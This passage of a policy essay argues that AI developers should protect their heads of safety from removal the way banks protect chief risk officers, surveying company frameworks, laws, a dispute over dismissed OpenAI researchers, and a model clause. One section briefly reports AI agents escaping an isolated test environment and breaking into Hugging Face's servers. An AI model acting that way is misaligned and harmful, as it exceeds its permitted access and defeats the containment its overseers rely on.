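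Rules that put a real obstacle in the way of removal seem easier for an officer to enforce. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the US government removed Michael Abramowitz, the director of the broadcaster Voice of America, after he refused a reassignment. The law required an advisory board's approval, which the government had not obtained. A district court blocked the removal, and an appeals court unanimously declined to suspend that order. The government could not fix the breach just by waiting 30 days, because it needed the board's consent. That ruling came before *Slaughter*, which may have weakened the constitutional basis for such limits on a President, but requiring a bank's board to vote on a removal does not raise that problem.

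The government had also removed the advisory board's members, so the board had no quorum to approve anything. A bank's controlling shareholder could try something similar by replacing reluctant directors before the vote on removing a CRO. None of the five provisions in the table prevents this, although a supervisor that has to assess the new directors could ask why the old ones left.

A right to be heard also belongs to the officer personally. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), it did so on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case. The law protects Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause, a protection that CROs usually lack. Still, a bank rule could require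 the directors to hear the CRO before they vote, and make a dismissal ineffective until they have done so. The CRO would be the obvious person to complain of a breach, and a court could order the hearing without judging the CRO's performance.

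## Who can remove the head of safety at an AI company today

None of the bank rules described so far applies to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and under California law an employer can normally dismiss someone at any time, without notice or a reason, unless a contract rules this out or the motive is unlawful. Both companies have set up unusual bodies to oversee safety, but these bodies mainly have power over models and directors, not over who holds the job of assessing the risks.

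### OpenAI's heads of safety and preparedness

It is unclear whom a removal rule would protect at OpenAI, because the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, mentions both a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for tracking AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

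In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and given the work to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). By the spokesperson's account, Jain holds the post most like a bank's chief risk officer.

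The Frontier Governance Framework gives the two heads little formal standing. They may propose changes to it, but so may the general counsel and several others. The framework has no rules on who appoints or removes the two heads, or on retaliation. OpenAI has to present any material change to the framework to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the change with reasons within 30 days. These requirements do not apply when OpenAI replaces the people who carry out the framework.

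The older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), describes how the company decides on safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Leadership can therefore overrule the staff who assess the risks. The same is true in a bank, but dismissing a bank's CRO often requires a board vote. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so these roles may change.

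These posts have changed hands often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, to research on AI reasoning. Another senior official responsible for catastrophic risk left the role in 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. There is no public evidence that OpenAI forced any of them out for giving warnings, and people change jobs often in this industry. But a bank in Luxembourg would have had to explain each of these changes to its supervisor, including the internal transfer.

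### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI, originally a nonprofit, restructured its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for commitments from OpenAI. The most detailed public account of how OpenAI has kept them is by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

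The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can make the corporation reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

The committee also has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. This could well cover dismissing the head of safety, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets the right. If it does cover dismissal, the committee already has a veto similar to that of many bank boards. Otherwise, OpenAI might be able to dismiss the head of safety without telling the committee beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024.

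Another undertaking requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety matters. Directors who voted to dismiss a head of safety for delaying a lucrative product might breach it. But the undertaking does not require Altman to bring such a dismissal to them.

The OpenAI Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain events, including a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission. Removing a head of safety is not among these events, or among the actions that need the Foundation's written approval, such as selling material assets. However, OpenAI's leaders have to meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, and officials could use a meeting to ask why someone left. Bank examiners can ask the same question, and they have far more staff to follow up on the answer.

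Even a clear veto would depend on directors with limited time and information. The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the corporation's. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such director and had not yet done so. Altman was the only manager on either board, so executives could not have outvoted the other directors. Not For Private Gain was more concerned about those other directors, because it believed most of them had business ties that could affect their judgement.

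### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic calls the job Responsible Scaling Officer, after its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards they need. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the officer oversaw the policy, approved relevant decisions to train or release models, and received staff reports of possible breaches. It did not specify who appoints or removes the officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it three times since, but none of the changes it summarises on its website concerns removal (Anthropic, 2026).

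In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The Basel Committee would not accept this combination in a large bank, because a chief risk officer should have no responsibility for the business that earns revenue, and Anthropic earns its revenue from the models its scientists develop. But a co-founder is much harder to remove than a hired manager. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A successor hired from outside would not have this influence.

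Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they generally elect and can remove a majority of its directors. If the chief executive dismissed the Responsible Scaling Officer for an unwelcome warning, the Trust could replace directors who had let it happen. That would be a drastic response to one dismissal, and the officer's successor would probably have started work by the time the new directors met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees acting together could overrule the Trust.

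The Trust has gained powers that could protect the officer's work, though not the officer's position. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also needs the approval of both its board and the Trust when its decision to go ahead rests partly on how much its model adds to existing risk.

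A chief executive gains less from installing a compliant officer if outsiders may check that officer's reports. The company must also brief the Trust regularly, so the trustees can ask about an officer's departure. Anthropic's summary of these changes does not mention a duty to tell the trustees when an officer leaves.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, with confidentiality meant to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026 the company published an expanded version of its policy on such reports, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. These arrangements are less useful to an officer who thinks a model is too dangerous even though the company has followed every step of its policy.

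If Anthropic went public, it would have to report some departures on Form 8-K. It would have to report its Responsible Scaling Officer's departure only under the same narrow conditions that apply to a bank's chief risk officer.

### Google DeepMind relies on councils

At Google DeepMind, several committees share responsibility for safety. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold. Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council. The framework does not identify a single head of safety or include rules for removing a council member.

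A council may be harder to silence than one officer, because a chief executive would have to deal with several people. But the company could change a council's members or give its work to another body without dismissing anyone, and a rule on removing a "head of safety" might not apply. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is listed, but the heads of these councils have not been among the executives whose departures it must report on Form 8-K.

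| Company | Who leads the assessment of severe risks | Published rule on removal | Board's role in a removal | Notice to anyone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, by the company's account in August 2026 | None in the Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear; a committee of the Foundation may have a veto | Not one of the events that require 21 days' notice |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | None in the 2024 policy or in the later changes the company has summarised | No known vote; the Trust elects most directors | No known duty |
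| Google DeepMind | Several councils | None in the 2025 framework | No known vote | No known duty |

### What the law requires in Europe, California and New York

The EU comes closest to describing a CRO for AI developers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, and divides responsibility for them much as a bank does. Some managers own the risks, others monitor them and support the owners, and an internal or external auditor checks the process. The board oversees all of this, and the Code refers to it by the banking phrase "management body in its supervisory function".

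A company can satisfy the Code's section on monitoring by making a senior executive responsible for it, such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development. The Code also treats independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture. But it has no rules on appointing or removing that executive and sets no minimum term, so a company could follow the Code's model exactly and still let its chief executive dismiss the risk officer without asking the board.

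The Code's other signs of a healthy culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the worker reasonably believes to be true. Its examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion and poor evaluations. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, and it gives people stronger rights than a voluntary code can. However, it mainly helps people who work in the EU, and most of the senior safety staff at these three companies work in California or London.

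California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that puts it into practice. They do not have to name a head of safety or limit who can remove one. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own risk management but gives the state ways to check their claims, and New York and Illinois have since followed this approach.

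Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework required a board vote to remove its head of safety, removing that person without one could break state law. The framework currently has no such requirement.

SB 53's whistleblower clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. That clearly includes a head of safety but not a sales manager who comes across a hidden test result, and it probably excludes outside contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that is covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects excluded employees who report suspected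 violations of law.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe the information shows that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

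This is better than the US statute for bank employees in one respect, because it can protect a head of safety who warns only the chief executive. But many disputes will be about whether a safeguard is good enough or whether testing needs another month. A head of safety may struggle to describe such a worry as a specific and substantial danger, particularly before the tests are complete.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee large AI developers. The Act does not appear to restrict the removal of safety officers, and it has no whistleblower clause. Employees in New York would rely on the state's general law, which protects current and former employees who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because that law is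 not limited to safety staff, other employees, such as sales managers, could be better protected in New York than in California.

### Suing afterwards or voting beforehand

Suppose a head of safety in California tells the chief executive on Monday that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. On Friday the chief executive dismisses her, saying the company needs a better manager. A week later her replacement approves the model and the company releases it.

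Under SB 53, a head of safety who is dismissed after giving a warning can sue. She has to show that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If it loses, it may have to pay her legal costs. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, but even a fast court would struggle to decide before the release.

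If removing the head of safety required the board's approval, the chief executive could not have removed her on Friday without calling a meeting. She would not have to hire a lawyer or prove why the chief executive wanted her gone. The requirement would apply even if her warning did not meet the statute's definition of danger, or if she had given no warning. The directors could ask about the model before its release, when the answer would still be useful.

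However, a deferential board might approve the head of safety's removal within an hour. She could then still need the whistleblower law, which can protect her even if every director agreed to the dismissal. The law also covers junior safety staff, whose dismissals a board could not practically vote on one by one. The prospect of a lawsuit may also deter some retaliation, especially now that the employer carries much of the burden of proof.

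### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, after a security incident. In July the company had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

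On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

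Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a press leak, and feared that the way OpenAI had handled and explained the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. If people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they argued, nobody at the company would know what was allowed.

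Much of the dispute concerns METR. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

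OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the same basic disagreement.

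The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI's statement on 9 October did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in describing their conduct as normal. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still share more than the company allowed. A developer has good reason to protect unreleased models and security details, but an evaluator can only do its work if staff feel safe answering its questions.

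SB 53 might not help the three much. Their work suggests that at least some of them would count as covered employees, but the clause would not cover information they gave to METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a serious danger with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissals.

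On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but OpenAI does not have to comply with it.

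Bank-style rules on removing the heads of control functions would not have covered Korbak, Wang or Balesni either, because they were researchers. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), but that is a much smaller role than running the company's whole safety function. Even if a rule had protected its head of safety, OpenAI could have dismissed all three without holding a board vote or notifying a regulator. Among the bank rules described earlier, Bahrain's 2014 rule comes closest to covering them, since it requires notice to the supervisor when a bank dismisses anyone who works in risk management.

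## Proposals to give AI developers bank-style removal rules

Since at least 2022, researchers have suggested that AI developers organise their risk controls the way banks do. The bills now before Congress mostly rely instead on outsiders to check the companies' work. A rule on removing heads of safety would fit with either approach, but the bank version of the rule depends on things some AI developers lack, such as directors who do not owe their seats to a founder.

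### Research on risk staff and auditors at AI companies

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied banks' three lines of defence to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The teams that build a model would be the first line. Schuett argued that this structure could reveal risks that no team was covering and help the board oversee management.

He made a fuller case for the auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Dangerous abilities can emerge in a model without anyone noticing, and a board that relies on managers for its information may underestimate the risk. Auditors who report directly to the board could inform it more accurately and hear whistleblowers' concerns. Schuett acknowledged that auditors add friction, may fail to spot bad practices, and can be captured by senior management. The risk of capture is the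 main reason such a proposal needs a removal rule.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need, how often they should audit, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Whether auditors are employees or outsiders also affects how they can be removed. An employee can see secret model details with less risk of a leak, but depends on the company for a job. An outside firm is less dependent because it has other clients, but the company can decline to renew its contract.

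Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place independent examiners inside AI companies, on the model of federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Large US banks have on-site examiners and are also subject to rules about their own risk officers.

### What the bills in Congress would require

The best-documented bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the July 2026 text, the sections on developers' reporting and outside verification do not restrict removing any officer or require a company to explain a departure, but several provisions come close.

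Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to assess, among other things, the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. An auditor could therefore criticise a company for leaving its head of safety powerless or leaving the post empty. But if the company dismissed its head of safety just after an audit, the criticism might not come until the next audit, a year later.

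Each large developer would also have to give the Commerce Department the names of three contacts, and update them by the date of any material change. If the head of safety were one of them, the department would learn promptly if that person left, but not why. The company could avoid this disclosure by naming other people, such as lawyers, as its contacts.

The bill would also create a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. A former head of safety could use it, but not to report a mere disagreement about a planned release. Officials would have to review reports from developers, but they "may" review reports from members of the public, who presumably include former employees.

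A removal rule could still be introduced through regulation. The July text requires the department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including the internal governance practices that put them into effect. Officials could arguably use this power to require a board vote before a company removes its head of safety.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have been proposed, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three in December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would use independent verification organisations. The comparison mentions no removal or notice rule for an internal officer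 in any of them.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Rule on removing an internal officer, or giving notice of it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Annual auditor, plus a licensed private verifier for the largest developers | None in the sections on reporting and verification |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | None described by Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with government approval before release | None described by Hashim and colleagues |
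| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | None described by Hashim and colleagues |

The companies' own proposals also emphasise outside checks. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's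 chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

Campaigners have not made protection for heads of safety a priority either. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate in a letter for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and respect for stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). The letter lists whistleblower protection among other measures that deserve attention, but does not mention protecting heads of safety.

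One likely reason is distrust of anything that resembles self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A head of safety is a company employee, so protecting the post may look like a substitute for real oversight, although bank law treats such protection as an aid to supervision.

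### Which protections would work at an AI developer

A board vote protects the head of safety only if enough directors are independent of the founder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace directors who resist him. Anthropic's trust elects most of its directors, which should help, and OpenAI's chief executive is the only manager on its boards. But a director can depend on the company without working for it, for example by running a firm that sells it chips or computing power. The SEC's rule for investment funds counts independent directors' votes separately, which makes it a better model than the EU's rule for banks. A rule for AI developers would also need to exclude large investors and suppliers from that count.

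Notifying a regulator is useful only if the regulator has staff who can act on the notice. In the United States, the office that would receive it does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the office. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar weakness in a plan OpenAI published in June 2026. The outside evaluator in that plan could not block a release, so the check would depend on a government agency's capacity.

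Europe is further ahead, because since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office still cannot easily see the judgements behind a company's safety claims, such as when to stop testing. A head of safety who leaves after a dispute over such a judgement could explain it to the Office.

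A regulator also needs a proportionate way to respond to a departure. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a departure alone would rarely prove such a risk. The text would also let officials order an extra assessment of the largest developers to monitor significant changes in risk. This is closer to the extra scrutiny a bank supervisor gives a bank that has just lost its CRO.

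Private access is harder to arrange than in banking, where a CRO might tell a supervisor about a bad loan. A head of safety might have to describe how a model helped testers design a virus, or how someone could steal the model, so officials would need vetted staff and a secure place to meet. The July text lets developers impose precautions on auditors, such as limiting note-taking and requiring them to read documents on the premises. Similar precautions could work for interviews if the company cannot use them to listen in or refuse a meeting. Written rules on whom staff may speak to would also help prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

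A fixed term requires a defined post, and AI developers have changed their safety posts often. Google DeepMind relies on councils instead of a single officer. A rule could solve this by requiring each developer to register one person responsible for assessing severe risks, whatever their title. The three-year minimum term for Indian chief compliance officers may be too long in AI, where an officer's technical knowledge can quickly go out of date. A two-year term would still cover many model releases.

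The term also has to protect the officer's shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. Suppose a head of safety earns $500,000 a year, has $3 million of shares that she will receive evenly over the next two years, and would need six months to find a similar job. If she is dismissed without notice, she loses $250,000 in salary and all the shares, or $3.25 million. With even a 10 percent chance of dismissal, a warning has an expected cost of $325,000. Twelve months' notice on salary alone lowers this only to $300,000. If the shares keep arriving during the notice year, it falls to $150,000. (The example ignores any shares that a new employer might offer.)

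### A model clause

A clause based on the bank rules could read as follows.

1. With the board's approval, the developer appoints one officer to lead the assessment of severe risks from its models, and gives the regulator the officer's name. The term is at least two years. If the developer ends it early, it continues the officer's salary and share awards until the term would have ended, except after serious misconduct.
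2. The developer may not dismiss or transfer the officer until the board has heard the officer and approved the decision. Approval requires a majority of all directors and a majority of the independent directors.
3. The chair of the board's safety committee notifies the regulator at least ten business days before a dismissal or transfer takes effect, and within two business days of a resignation or agreed exit. The notice gives the reasons and circumstances, and includes any agreement with the officer.
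4. A departing officer gives the directors and the regulator a written explanation. The regulator offers the officer a private meeting within five business days of the notice. No agreement may prevent either. A successor, including an acting one, must have the board's approval and read the explanation before starting.
5. The developer may suspend the officer on full pay at once, if it tells the regulator the same day.
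6. If the officer has objected in writing to the release of a model, only the independent directors may approve that release while the officer is suspended or facing removal, or while the post is vacant.

The separate vote of independent directors comes from the SEC's fund rule, and the duty to include any exit agreement comes from Luxembourg. The written explanation follows Canada's rule for actuaries, and the private meeting follows Bahrain's for heads of internal audit. The provision on disputed releases adapts India's draft rule on risks taken against the CRO's advice. The continued share awards are an addition for AI companies. The clause gives the regulator no veto, because of the problems Bahrain's banks raised.

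### One removal, day by day

Suppose a developer has nine directors: two executives, one representative of a large investor, and six independents. It plans to release a model on day 15, a Monday.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1, Monday | The head of safety objects to the release in writing. In tests, the model gave some users help with a dangerous virus, and she wants four more weeks to fix it. |
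| 3, Wednesday | The chief executive asks the board to dismiss her, saying that she manages her team badly. |
| 4, Thursday | The chief executive suspends her on full pay, and the company tells the regulator. Only the independent directors can now approve the release. |
| 8, Monday | The board hears from both of them. Seven directors vote to dismiss her, including four of the six independents. |
| 9, Tuesday | The chair of the safety committee sends the regulator the reasons and circumstances, including her objection to the release. |
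| 11, Thursday | She sends her own explanation to the directors and the regulator. |
| 12, Friday | Officials meet her privately. She tells them which tests went badly and who has the results. |
| 15, Monday | The independent directors have not approved the release, so the model stays unreleased. Officials ask the company for the test results. |
| 17, Wednesday | The independent directors see the results of a repeat test and postpone the release by three weeks. |
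| 23, Tuesday | The dismissal takes effect. An acting head, who has the board's approval and has read her explanation, takes over. |

The head of safety loses her job, but her warning reaches the directors, the regulator and her successor before the release. She would have kept the post if one more independent director had voted against the dismissal, because only three of the six would then have supported it.

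If the chief executive instead persuades her to resign on day 3 in return for a payment, no vote takes place. The company then has until day 5 to notify the regulator and hand over the agreement, and officials must offer her a meeting by day 12 at the latest. That still leaves the officials a little time before the planned release.

Under the clause, the board could still approve a more compliant successor on day 10. The successor could read her explanation, take over on day 11 and withdraw the objection, and the company could then release the model on day 15 by its normal procedure. The regulator would know about the dispute but would need other powers to stop the release. Drafters could close this gap by keeping a disputed release under the independent directors' control until they have dealt with the objection, even if someone new holds the post.

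The example also depends on officials responding within days and the directors asking for another test. If the board were passive and the regulator had ten staff, the company might produce well-written documents under the same clause and still go ahead with the release on day 15.

### Objections and replies

The clause lets the board dismiss a head of safety for any reason, which limits the risk of entrenching a bad one. In the example, the process takes less than three weeks from the chief executive's request. A head of safety would gain little by objecting to every model to make herself harder to dismiss, because the independent directors could overrule each objection. Paying out the rest of her term is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

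The clause would slow some decisions, and a few weeks can matter when rivals release new models every month or two. But most of the delay would affect the officer's departure rather than the company's products. A model would need the independent directors' approval only if there were a written objection to it, and they could give that approval the same day. If the company suspected the officer of leaking secrets, it could suspend her immediately. A legal duty would also be fairer than a voluntary one, because a company that adopted the clause on its own would face a delay that its competitors avoided.

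The objection that the government could misuse the information is harder to answer, particularly in the United States. A departing officer's explanation could reveal unreleased models, security weaknesses and embarrassing quarrels. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security and have the final say over emergency orders. An administration could leak the explanation or use it as a pretext to restrict the models of a company it disliked. It could also suppress the explanation to protect a company it favoured.

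The law could limit who may read these documents and require that they be used only for safety oversight. The July text restricts access to incident reports to officials who need to know, and exempts verifiers' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. Sending a copy of the notice to a state attorney general would make the notice harder for one administration to ignore, but would give another elected politician the chance to misuse it. The safest version would leave technical details out of the written notice and discuss them only in the private meeting. None of these measures would stop a determined official, so the case for the clause is stronger where the regulator has some independence from politicians.

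A company could also advertise its protected head of safety as proof that its models are safe. But a protected officer can still misjudge the risks, and methods for measuring the risks of AI are less mature than those for measuring the risk of a loan. Schuett noted that the benefit of internal auditors depends on whether they can recognise bad practices. Regulators can reduce the danger of false assurance by testing models themselves, or having others do so, whatever the head of safety concludes.

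### Evaluators inside the company

An AI company's chief executive cannot dismiss government evaluators who work inside the company, which gives them a clear advantage over its head of safety. Under the SAFE AI draft, these evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hungary has proposed similar EU teams, according to Martino Lena.

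But evaluators are outsiders and may not know what to ask for. A head of safety hears about an abandoned test or a worried engineer during ordinary work, while an evaluator may learn of it only if someone mentions it. Staff have less reason to do so after watching the company dismiss a colleague for speaking up. Governments will also struggle to recruit enough qualified evaluators, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

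A developer chooses and pays its private verifier, so it can replace one that is too strict. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to report to officials and the company at the same time, but its verification section does not limit the developer's freedom to switch verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. A rule like the one for US listed companies that change auditors would help, because the old verifier could publicly contradict the developer's account of the switch.

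| | Head of safety under the clause | Private verifier | Government evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end the role | The board, with a majority of its independent directors | Usually the developer, by changing verifiers | The government |
| Access to informal information | Good | Limited | Moderate, depending on staff |
| Power over a release | Can object, but not block it | Can alert officials | Can test the model; officials may block it |
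| Main weakness | A deferential board | Dependence on the client | Recruitment and political control |

The clause and the evaluators would work better together. The head of safety could tell evaluators where to look, and they could check whether her concerns were justified. If she left suddenly, they would already know the models well enough to question the company's explanation.

The two could also start at different times. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A developer could adopt the board vote, the fixed term and the provision on disputed releases now by board resolution. California could enforce them if the developer wrote them into its published safety framework.
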